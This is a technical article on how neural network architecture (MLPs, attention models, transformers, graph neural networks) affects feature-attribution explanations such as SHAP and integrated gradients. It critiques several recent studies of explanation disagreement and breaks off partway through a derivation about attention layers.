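# How network architecture changes explanations: MLPs, attention models, transformers and graph neural networks

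## The four architectures and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The network's architecture specifies which quantities it combines, in what order, and by which operations. Even a small trained network has too many weights for anyone to tell from them why it made a prediction. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, most of which return a score for each part of the input, such as each word of a review or each pixel of a photograph. Researchers developed many of these methods for one architecture, and users later applied them to others. Two networks with different architectures can predict equally well and still receive quite different explanations, sometimes because the networks work differently and sometimes because of a quirk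 of the method.

### Where the inputs meet

The most important feature of an architecture for explanation is where and how it combines information from different parts of the input, because this mixing makes it hard to tell how much each part contributed to the output.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes a vector of fixed length, for instance the twenty entries of a loan application. Each of its layers multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry:

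$$h^{\ell+1} = \sigma(W^{\ell} h^{\ell} + b^{\ell})$$

A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights that combine features here are fixed once training ends, so income has the same coefficient in a given first-layer unit for every applicant, though the ReLU may set that unit to zero for some of them.

An attention-pooling model suits inputs of varying length, such as sentences. An encoder turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector $h_j$. The model gives every vector a score $s(h_j)$, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the average:

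$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s(h_j))}{\sum_k \exp(s(h_k))}$$

A small classifier then turns $c$ into the prediction. If the encoder handles each token separately, the model combines the tokens only in one weighted average, whose weights it computes anew for each sentence. A recurrent encoder reads the sentence word by word and carries a running state, so it mixes the words before the averaging starts. In that case, $\alpha_j$ is the weight of a position whose vector already contains information about other words.

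A transformer repeats the averaging, and does it for every token. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, writes a layer in two steps, here with a single set of attention weights:

$$\tilde{h}_i^{\ell} = \sum_j w_{ij} W_V^{\ell} h_j^{\ell}, \qquad w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(W_Q^{\ell} h_i^{\ell} \cdot W_K^{\ell} h_j^{\ell}\right)$$

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{MLP}\left(\mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(h_i^{\ell} + \tilde{h}_i^{\ell}\right)\right)$$

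Training determines the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the softmax again converts scores into weights that sum to one. Real transformers compute several such averages, called heads, in parallel and combine the results. Adding the old vector $h_i$ back in is a residual connection, and LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. Transformers combine information from different tokens through repeated weighted averages, so by the second layer each token's vector holds averages of averages. Between these averaging steps, an MLP processes each token separately. Joshi points out that this MLP has considerably more trainable weights than the attention step, so a transformer being compared with an MLP is itself largely made of MLPs.

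Graph neural networks (GNNs) take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer a node $i$ receives a message from every neighbour $j$ in its neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(i)$, pools the messages with an operation $\bigoplus$ that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and updates its own vector:

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi\left(h_i^{\ell},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \psi\left(h_i^{\ell}, h_j^{\ell}\right)\right)$$

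In Joshi's general form, both $\psi$ and $\phi$ are MLPs. Information travels only along edges, so after $L$ layers a node's vector depends on nodes at most $L$ edges away. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes eight networks of this kind. One of them, the graph convolutional network, weights each neighbour according to how many edges the two nodes have, while the graph attention network learns to compute the weights. In all of them, another MLP produces the final prediction, either from each node's vector or, for a label on the whole graph, from a pooled vector of all the nodes.

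These families overlap. Self-attention is message passing on a graph where every token is a node and every node has an edge to every other. The message from $j$ to $i$ is $w_{ij} W_V h_j$, and the pooling operation is a sum. Joshi derives the transformer's update from the GNN's in this way, *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the same point as a theorem, and *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) treats the attention matrix as a substitute for the table of edges. Conversely, a graph attention network is close to a transformer in which each node attends only to its neighbours. One remaining difference affects explanations directly. A molecule's edges are data that vary from one molecule to the next and can be deleted, and an explanation may consist of them (a subgraph). A transformer's complete graph is the same for all sentences of equal length, so only the weights on its edges carry information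 about a particular sentence.

### Scores for inputs

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. Six methods recur in comparisons between architectures.

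The gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. It takes little compute to calculate, but it can miss a feature that clearly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so at $x=2$ the gradient is zero and the only feature gets no credit.

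Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model without an intercept, this is the coefficient times the value, a product that analysts have long inspected. It has the same blind spot as the gradient and also gives zero in the example.

Integrated gradients repairs this. The method moves from the baseline $r$ to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

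$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl((1-t)\,r + t\,x\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called conservation or completeness.

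SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the output one would expect knowing none of the features, reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in the expected output when its turn comes. Since the order matters, the score is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

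where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. A network cannot run on an input with holes in it, so in practice the software fills the holes with values from other examples, usually as if the features were independent. When they are not, the fillings can produce inputs that never occur.

LIME switches random parts of the input on and off, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. Each part's coefficient is its score. Lundberg and Lee showed that this regression gives Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that SHAP uses, under one particular weighting, but not under LIME's own.

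Occlusion is the plainest of the six: replace feature $i$ with a neutral value and record how far the output falls.

The simple function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1) shows how far these can differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through this example for integrated gradients and Shapley values in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The remaining rows follow from the definitions.

| Method | Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Reason |
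|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | 1, 1 | each input's rate of change equals the other input's value |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | ½, ½ | both inputs rise together along the line |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0, 1 | only $x_2$ changes |
| Shapley values, absent means 0 | ½, ½ | whichever input comes last gets all the credit, half the time each |
| LIME, absent means 0 | between ½ and 1 each | depends on how strongly the weighting favours nearby variants |
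| Occlusion with 0 | 1, 1 | removing either input brings the output to 0 |

None of these rows contains an error. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution is meaningful only with its baseline and its definition of a missing feature. A comparison between architectures therefore has to hold both constant, because otherwise it measures the effect of those choices.

### What a method needs from the network

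Textbooks divide explanation methods into model-agnostic ones, which work on any model, and model-specific ones. Model-agnostic methods, such as LIME, occlusion and the general version of SHAP, need only inputs and outputs, so they can be used without "opening" the black box (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Model-specific methods use intermediate quantities, such as attention weights, or pass credit back through the network layer by layer under special rules, as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT do. Some of these methods cannot be applied to every architecture. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies attention matrices across layers, so it is undefined for a convolutional network, which has no such matrices. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) leaves cells of its benchmark empty for this reason.

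Gradients and integrated gradients fit neither description well. Computing them requires access to the network's internals, but the result depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks with the same output for every input have the same gradients everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and show that LRP and DeepLIFT lack it. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as invariant under their standard rules, which seems to contradict the earlier paper's counterexample. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that when a method lacks this property, its scores may carry information about the architecture.

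Mechanistic explanations, unlike attributions, describe the steps between input and output in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the internal activations, often a direction, that represents some property such as "this text is in French". Researchers search for features with tools like sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out part of the task. For a network that adds two numbers, an attribution might give each number half the credit, whether the network adds digit by digit or by some stranger procedure. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the procedure. Two architectures can therefore have identical attributions but different mechanisms.

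### Faithful, plausible, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could use the more convincing explanations to decide which answers to trust, but none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its output. Human ratings therefore measure only plausibility. So does agreement with human labels, since a model may be right for reasons that no annotator thought of.

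Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no record of the model's true reasons to compare with. The usual substitute is erasure, which tests whether the output changes when the highest-scoring parts are removed (comprehensiveness) or holds when only those parts are kept (sufficiency). But an image with parts removed is unlike the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell such artefacts from faults in the model or the explanation method. Nine years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

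"Stability" covers three comparisons that call for different experiments. Input stability compares one network's explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction. A strict version requires the ratio $\lVert a(u)-a(v)\rVert \,/\, \lVert u-v\rVert$ to stay at or below a fixed ceiling $L$ for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$, where $a(u)$ and $a(v)$ are their lists of scores. The gradient of a ReLU network fails this test because it is constant within regions of the input space and jumps at their borders. High input stability does not prove that a method is good, since a method that returned the same picture for every photograph would be perfectly stable.

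Retraining stability compares two networks of the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights or on different portions of the data. Cross-architecture agreement compares networks of different architectures, such as an MLP and a transformer, on the same input and prediction. A sound experiment measures both. If explanations of two MLPs that differ only in their random seed identify different features as important, an equally large difference between an MLP and a transformer is not evidence that architecture affects the explanation.

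Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness often rest on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, if two models make the same predictions, any method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption but do not defend it. It is weak for networks with different architectures, which may agree on every test example while relying on different evidence.

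### Three claims inside one phrase

When an MLP and a transformer get different explanations, the networks may simply compute different functions. Two networks can have equal test scores but rely on different information, and the difference may show only on inputs where that information conflicts. A faithful method should then explain them differently.

An explanation method can also give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose two shop tills take ten pounds off whenever a customer buys a shirt with a pair of trousers, but one prints the discount against the shirt and the other splits it between the two items. The itemised receipts differ even though the total is the same for every possible basket. LRP and DeepLIFT can differ between networks in this way because they follow the intermediate steps. Different methods can also disagree about a single network.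 For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that a preference between the two is somewhat subjective.

The remaining possibility is that the method works worse on one of the architectures. Nishankar and colleagues seem to have found such a case with Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's last layer of spatial features. They counted how often the hottest pixel fell inside a box around the object. It did so 98% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 55% of the time for EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 60% of the time. The box tests plausibility, so a transformer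 that used the background could also score low, but that is unlikely here because integrated gradients scored 90% on the same transformer. It is less certain that the architecture caused the failure, because the networks also differed in size, and they note that the benchmark's design does not separate architecture from capacity.

Implementation invariance can partly distinguish these cases. If gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP or occlusion, computed exactly and with the same settings, differ between two networks, the networks' functions must differ at some of the inputs the method evaluated. For occlusion and SHAP, those inputs include half-blanked images and improbable mixtures of features, so the networks may still agree on every input a user would submit. With LRP or DeepLIFT, the explanations may differ only because credit was propagated differently through the two networks, even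 if their functions are identical.

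## Why models with the same predictions can have different explanations

SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, so two models with different SHAP values must give different outputs for some input. That input may never occur in the data, in which case accuracy tests on that data won't reveal the difference.

### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a table of customers has two yes-or-no columns, "owns a car" ($x_1$) and "pays car tax" ($x_2$), which are equal in every row. Half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ all output 0 for customers without a car and 1 for customers with one, so their predictions on this table are identical.

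To explain the output at (1, 1), SHAP software needs each model's expected output given none, one or both of the features. For $x_1$ alone, it keeps $x_1 = 1$ and copies $x_2$ from randomly chosen rows, which produces (1, 1) and (1, 0) equally often.

| Model | Given neither | Given $x_1$ | Given $x_2$ | Given both | SHAP values for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
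| $x_2$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | ½ | ¾ | ¾ | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the averaging model, revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from ½ to ¾, and revealing it last raises the output from ¾ to 1, so $x_1$ scores 0.25 in either order. The three models differ only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent people who own a car without paying tax or pay tax without owning a car. The table contains no such people, but the software creates them when it fills in a missing feature, and they cause all the disagreement between the models' scores.

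Filling $x_2$ only from rows where $x_1 = 1$ avoids these impossible customers. Either feature then determines the other, so the expected output given one of them is 1 for every model, and all three models get (0.25, 0.25). This version of SHAP therefore gives $x_2$ half the credit even in the model $x_1$, which never uses $x_2$. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to correlated features among the known limits of Shapley scores, and says that the choice of value function (the rule for a missing feature) affects the scores substantially. The version that fills features independently is needed to find out what the model would do with a faulty record, while the conditional version is suited to finding out which columns carry the information.

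Real tables rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but they often contain near-copies and interchangeable groups of features. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that when no single feature dominates, different families of classifiers rely on different subsets of features. In its collection of songs labelled by mood, explanations from an attribution method called FLEX differed most between families for the label "happy-pleased". For this label, the explanations also did not agree with the classifiers' internal importance scores, so it is uncertain how well they reflect what the classifiers used.

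### How training selects one of the functions

Any model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the customer table perfectly. Since the data don't single out one of these models, the training procedure and the form of the model determine which one is learned.

A decision tree needs only one split, on either column, because the other column then adds no information. All the credit therefore goes to one copy, chosen by a tie-breaking rule. A random forest averages many trees and considers only a random selection of columns at each split, so some trees use $x_1$ and others $x_2$, and their average is close to $(x_1+x_2)/2$. A linear model with a penalty on squared weights also gives $(x_1+x_2)/2$, because for a given $w_1 + w_2$, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is smallest when the weights are equal.

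In an MLP, the result depends partly on the random starting weights. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the feature it multiplies. Since the two columns always have the same value, a unit's weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive identical updates throughout training. The initial difference between them therefore remains after training, unless a penalty on large weights has shrunk it. Two MLPs with different seeds can make the same predictions on every row of the table but different predictions at (1, 0), which is enough to change their SHAP values.

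This argument does not carry over to FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables. *MultiTab* (2025) describes how it turns each column into its own vector and applies self-attention across the columns. The two copies start with different vectors and receive different attention weights, so they get different updates, and the network could come to rely on one copy early in training and continue to do so. Experiments would have to show how often this happens. *MultiTab* contrasts the design with MLPs, which it says treat features independently apart from shared weights. The first layer of an MLP already mixes all the features, so this description is loose, but an MLP does lack a step in which the value of one column sets the weight of another. *TabNet* (2019) presents a single network that selects features and reasons with them, using attention to pick a few columns at each step. A preference for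 few columns should favour relying on one copy and ignoring the other.

### The "Explanation Lottery"

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tried to measure how often models that agree on a decision get different explanations for it. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that one type of model can represent. The main experiment uses two classes, models that combine decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and linear models (logistic regression). Thackshanaramana trained all five algorithms with default settings three times on each of 24 datasets, which gave 360 models. The datasets have between 4 and 856 features and cover credit, medicine, criminal justice and other fields. Average test accuracy was between 79% and 83%.

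In the paper, two models are prediction-equivalent on a dataset if they assign the same class to every row. The experiment uses a weaker condition and compares explanations only on the test rows where all five models agree, which are 68.3% of the rows on average. At least one model gave a different answer on each of the other rows, so many of the pairs do not meet the paper's definition. The headline count of 93,510 comparisons counts each pair of models once for every row compared. Five algorithms, 24 datasets and three runs yield only 720 pairs of trained models.

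For each comparison, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by SHAP value under both models and computed the Spearman correlation of the two rankings, which is 1 for the same order and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.5, the threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. This difference was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets.

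The two models often disagreed about features that people would act on, differing in at least one of their top three in 76.8% of comparisons. XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income bracket for each of 200 people from the Adult dataset, but their explanations differed. XGBoost's leading features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see sex among the leading features only for logistic regression.

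The models are equivalent only in their final labels, but the paper's mathematics applies SHAP to the scores behind those labels, so different explanations don't show that the models relied on different features while computing the same thing. For example, a lender might approve an applicant only if income ($x_1$) and collateral ($x_2$) are both sufficient, where the two features are independent and each equals 1 half the time. One model scores applicants by $x_1x_2$ and another by $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Both approve scores above ¾, so they make the same decision for all four possible applicants. For an applicant with income but no collateral, the SHAP values are (⅛, −⅜) in the product model and (¼, −¼) in the averaging model. Both explanations are right, because the models give this applicant different scores, 0 and ½. A study of models with the same predictions should match their scores, not just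 their labels.

The software is another possible cause. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP, a sampling method, for logistic regression. The paper defines TreeSHAP through conditional expectations, whereas KernelSHAP normally fills in features independently. In the customer table, these two rules gave (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0) for the same model, so part of the gap between trees and linear models could come from the rules. Sarpong and Commey recommend confirming that both calculations explain the same output at the same level of detail, and then comparing their value functions, before concluding anything from a disagreement. Thackshanaramana also repeated the comparison on five of the datasets with LIME, using the same procedure for both model classes, and found a gap of only 0.078, against 0.261 with SHAP. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's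 linear approximation, but the use of a common procedure might explain it just as well.

### A correlation of exactly 1.000

To rule out chance in training, Thackshanaramana compared models on 20 datasets, using the same training and test rows for every model. Agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369, with substantial disagreement in 61.9% of cases. Agreement between two XGBoost models with different seeds was 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000. Thackshanaramana calls this the paper's central empirical result and concludes that training variance "explains nothing".

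The correlation was exactly 1 in every case, almost certainly because the two XGBoost models were identical. With default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every column for each tree, so changing the seed does not change the model. The result confirms that TreeSHAP is deterministic, but it does not show how much explanations vary when training varies, as it does in a neural network. Subtracting 0.369 from 1.000 therefore overstates the effect of the model class. The main experiment has a more informative comparison. XGBoost and LightGBM, two very similar algorithms, agreed at 0.734, and XGBoost and random forest agreed at 0.612.

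### What happened with neural networks

A further experiment added MLPs, and for a comparison of architectures it is the most useful part of the paper.

| Pair | Mean correlation | Substantial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| MLP and MLP | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| MLP and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| MLP and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

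Explanations from two MLPs agree only slightly more than explanations from an MLP and a tree-based model (0.552 against 0.509). If an MLP and a tree-based model have different explanations, much of the difference may not come from the architecture, because training the MLP twice could produce a difference nearly as large.

Still, retraining does not seem to explain all of the disagreement. If the model class made no difference, an MLP and a tree model should agree about as well as the average of MLP pairs and tree pairs, which is 0.63, but they agree at only 0.51. The gap of about 0.12 is rough, since the tree pairs mix two algorithms and the paper gives no margin of error for these averages. Thackshanaramana suspects that the MLPs reach different solutions depending on their starting weights and the order of the training examples, but did not test this. The paper describes the result as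 a limitation of the account and "not merely a footnote". The study did not include transformers.

### The theorem and where it fails

The paper also offers a proof that explanations from different classes must differ, however much data there is. It defines the agreement gap as

$$\Delta = \rho_{\text{intra}} - \rho_{\text{inter}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{intra}}$ is the expected correlation between the explanations of two prediction-equivalent tree models, and $\rho_{\text{inter}}$ the same for a tree model and a linear one. Let $f^*$ be the true function that generated the data. If it contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of feature $i$ depends on the value of feature $j$, the theorem claims that $\Delta$ stays above some positive constant.

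The argument begins with the SHAP values of a linear model, which are

$$\varphi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

so the score of one feature never depends on the value of another. A tree model that has learned the interaction has an extra term:

$$\varphi_i \approx \bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)\,\bigl(\beta_i + \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])\bigr)$$

Any two tree models approach $f^*$ as the amount of data grows, so according to the proof, their SHAP values approach each other and the correlation between those values goes to 1. When a tree model is compared with a linear model, the extra term reverses the sign of some SHAP values and keeps the correlation below $1 - c\,|\alpha_{ij}|$.

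The core of this argument is right when features are independent. A linear model cannot represent an interaction, a tree can, and their SHAP values will reflect the difference. With correlated features, however, the two halves of the proof need different definitions of SHAP. The formula for linear models holds if the software fills in missing features independently, but the proof starts from conditional expectations and then replaces them with unconditional ones. That step fails in the customer table, where the conditional rule gives the linear model $x_1$ the scores (0.25, 0.25) and the formula gives (0.5, 0). Using the independent rule throughout would fix this step but break the claim about two tree models. A tree that splits on $x_1$ and a tree that splits on $x_2$ are both perfect on that table, and no amount of extra data will separate them, yet their SHAP values remain (0.5, 0) and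 (0, 0.5).

The last step also has a gap, because a change of sign need not change a ranking. For example, scores of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1) put the features in the same order. In addition, almost no pairs of models meet all the theorem's assumptions unless the interaction never moves a case across the threshold, as in the lender example. Otherwise, as the dataset grows, a tree model that approaches $f^*$ and a linear model that cannot will eventually label some row differently.

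The data are consistent with the theorem, but also with another explanation. The rate of substantial disagreement was 12.3% on a banknote dataset with 4 features and 61.4% on a text dataset with 856. Thackshanaramana attributes the difference to more interactions. But a dataset with 856 features also has many more features that can substitute for one another, and the customer table shows that such features can cause disagreement without any interaction.

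For neural networks, the theorem's exception matters more than its main result. According to the paper, the gap is zero if the two classes can approximate the same functions on average over the data. A large enough MLP can approximate any reasonable function of a fixed number of inputs, and as far as is known, so can a large enough transformer on inputs of fixed length. If so, the theorem implies no gap between them. Large sums of deep trees are equally flexible, so it is odd that the paper cites the gap between MLPs and trees as support. Any difference between an MLP and a transformer on tabular data has to come from which functions training tends to find and from the limited size of real networks. The theorem covers neither of these, because it is about which functions a class can represent.

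### The noise that an architecture claim has to beat

Retraining, different hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and random sampling in the SHAP calculation all contribute to differences between explanations within a single architecture.

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained an MLP with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units 200 times, with different seeds, on each of five splits of the Adult income data. For each run, Bensmail averaged the SHAP values over people near the decision boundary, then looked for clusters among the 200 resulting lists for each split. Every split produced two clusters. Mean accuracy stayed between 85.2% and 85.5%, with a spread of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Bensmail's reported entropies imply that the smaller cluster held between about 34% and 41% of the runs, so both were common. The clusters differed most in the score for capital gains, which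 was strongly negative in one and weakly negative in the other. The same procedure found a single cluster on a breast cancer dataset.

The amount of retraining noise depends on the data, so a researcher cannot use a figure from another dataset. Positive and negative scores from different people can also cancel out in Bensmail's averages, which may hide some differences in individual explanations. Hyperparameters can also change explanations, even when training doesn't use a random seed. For logistic regression on the breast cancer data, the strength of the penalty on large weights determined which cluster the explanation fell into.

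Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined sampling noise more closely in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They gave the model and the SHAP calculation separate random seeds and varied one while holding the other fixed. Their six models included an MLP, an FT-Transformer, three tree-based models and TabPFN, a pretrained network for small tables. They explained all six with KernelSHAP, which removes the difference in software that complicates the lottery study. On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, most of the variation came from retraining. On the large one, with 45,960, the trained models were fairly stable and the SHAP calculation contributed more.

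The SHAP calculation varies mainly because the software fills in missing features from a small random sample of rows, here 50 or 100. The large dataset has only eight features, so the software can go through all 256 subsets of them, and a larger sample of rows should reduce the variation. In one example from a German credit dataset, an FT-Transformer rejected a loan application with high confidence. One run of the explainer ranked savings, employment and loan duration highest, while another run on the same model and applicant ranked checking account, existing credit and credit history highest.

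Explanations varied more for the MLP and the FT-Transformer than for the tree models and TabPFN. Disagreement about their top three features came close to a random reference level, while the numerical distance between the lists of scores stayed near zero. The measure of disagreement is coarse, since replacing one of the three features raises it from 0 to 0.5. Hwang and colleagues created the reference level by slightly shuffling a common ranking, and chose the amount of shuffling to match the variability they had observed. The level therefore does not represent pure chance, and being close to it is weaker evidence of instability than the word "random" suggests.

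The difference between rankings and distances matters for the lottery study, which compares rankings. Thackshanaramana dismisses sampling noise because the variance of KernelSHAP's values on one model was 0.007, against 0.145 between models. Variance measures the size of changes, but even small changes can reorder features with similar scores, so the control for sampling noise should also compare rankings.

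Averaging explanations over many cases reduces some of this noise. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* averaged the absolute SHAP values over patients before ranking the features, and found correlations of 0.86 between XGBoost and LightGBM, 0.82 between XGBoost and random forest, and 0.67 between random forest and LightGBM. These are higher than the lottery study's correlations for the same pairs on individual rows, but the two studies also used different data. Even with averaging, mean smoothness ranked 9th, 20th and 10th in the three models. A comparison between architectures needs a baseline that uses the same kind of explanation, individual or averaged.

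For single decisions, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, which is the average rank correlation between explanations across all pairs of models in a group that makes the same prediction. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they scored below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these percentages, so they may work less well on other data. The group could also consist of retrained copies of a single MLP, which would show whether an explanation survives retraining before another architecture is introduced.

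### MLPs and attention models on tables

An MLP and an attention-based network should be easiest to compare on tabular data, because both take the same columns and a column's score means the same thing in both. Their accuracy is also often similar. In a large comparison, *Tabular Data* (2024) found that transformers did no better than MLPs with residual connections. But no study seems to have used one attribution method, with retraining as a control, to measure how well an MLP's explanations agree with those of an FT-Transformer or TabNet.

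*A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* uses SHAP for its MLPs and attention weights for its FT-Transformer, on the grounds that each method suits its architecture. This may be sensible for a clinician who has settled on one model, but it means that the explanation method changes along with the architecture. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which popular explanation methods applied to the same model had median rank correlations below 0.5, so a difference between SHAP on an MLP and attention weights on a transformer could come entirely from the methods.

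*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* applies SHAP to both of its models, XGBoost and TabNet, on two target datasets. It reports little or no overlap between the two models' top ten features on the same target. However, the four lists contain 33 different features, so at most seven of the 40 entries are repeats. This means a model's lists for the two targets share at most 3.5 features on average. Because overlap was also low when the architecture stayed the same, it is hard to say how much of the difference between the models the architecture caused.

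Unequal accuracy can also make such a comparison misleading. A *Correction* to a study of staff turnover in healthcare reports the AUC of several networks trained under one protocol. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The MLP reached 0.916 and the FT-Transformer 0.932, a difference well within the spread between test folds, but TabNet reached 0.785. If TabNet's explanations differed from the MLP's on this data, the most likely reason would be that TabNet had learned the task badly. It would be fairer to compare the MLP with the FT-Transformer.

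Hwang and colleagues used the same KernelSHAP settings and repeated seeds for an MLP and an FT-Transformer, but they compared explanations only within each architecture. The test still needs the correlation between the MLP's and the FT-Transformer's explanations for the same people, compared with the average agreement within each architecture.

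## Passing credit backwards through MLP layers and attention layers

In a ReLU MLP without biases, the scores from gradient times input add up exactly to the output, so a reader can treat each score as a share of the result. In a transformer, the scores usually do not add up to the output, and researchers have designed rules for attention layers to restore this property.

### Why the scores add up in an MLP

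Consider a small MLP with ReLU activations and no biases:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At the input (3, 1), the two hidden units have the values 2 and 1, and the output is 3. Small changes to the input leave both units positive, so near this point the ReLUs have no effect and the network is the linear function $(x_1-x_2)+x_2=x_1$. Its gradient is (1, 0), and gradient times input gives (3, 0), which adds up to 3.

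The same argument works for every ReLU network without biases. As long as the same hidden units stay positive, the network computes $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the gradient, and therefore

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=w\cdot x=f(x)$$

We can also derive the equation above without looking at regions. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every hidden value and the output, and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions guarantees the equation for any differentiable function that scales in this way. A layer may therefore break conservation if its output does not grow in proportion to its input.

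Biases do not grow with the input, so the scores leave them out. If the first hidden unit has a bias of 1, the output at (3, 1) rises to 4, but the gradient is still (1, 0) and the scores still add up to 3, which is 1 less than the output because of the bias. In a larger network this gap varies between inputs, because a hidden unit's bias contributes only when the unit is positive. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ in the first section gets a zero score at $x=2$ because its whole output there comes from a bias.

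### Why they do not add up in attention

An attention layer multiplies values by weights, and it computes both from the same tokens. In the smallest example, each token is a single number that serves as its own attention score and its own value:

$$f(x)=\sum_i p_i\,x_i,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

At $x=(1,0)$ the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is 0.731. Doubling the input to (2, 0) raises the output to 1.762, which is more than double, because the first token's weight also rises, to 0.881. The gradient contains both effects:

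$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=p_j+p_j\,(x_j-f)$$

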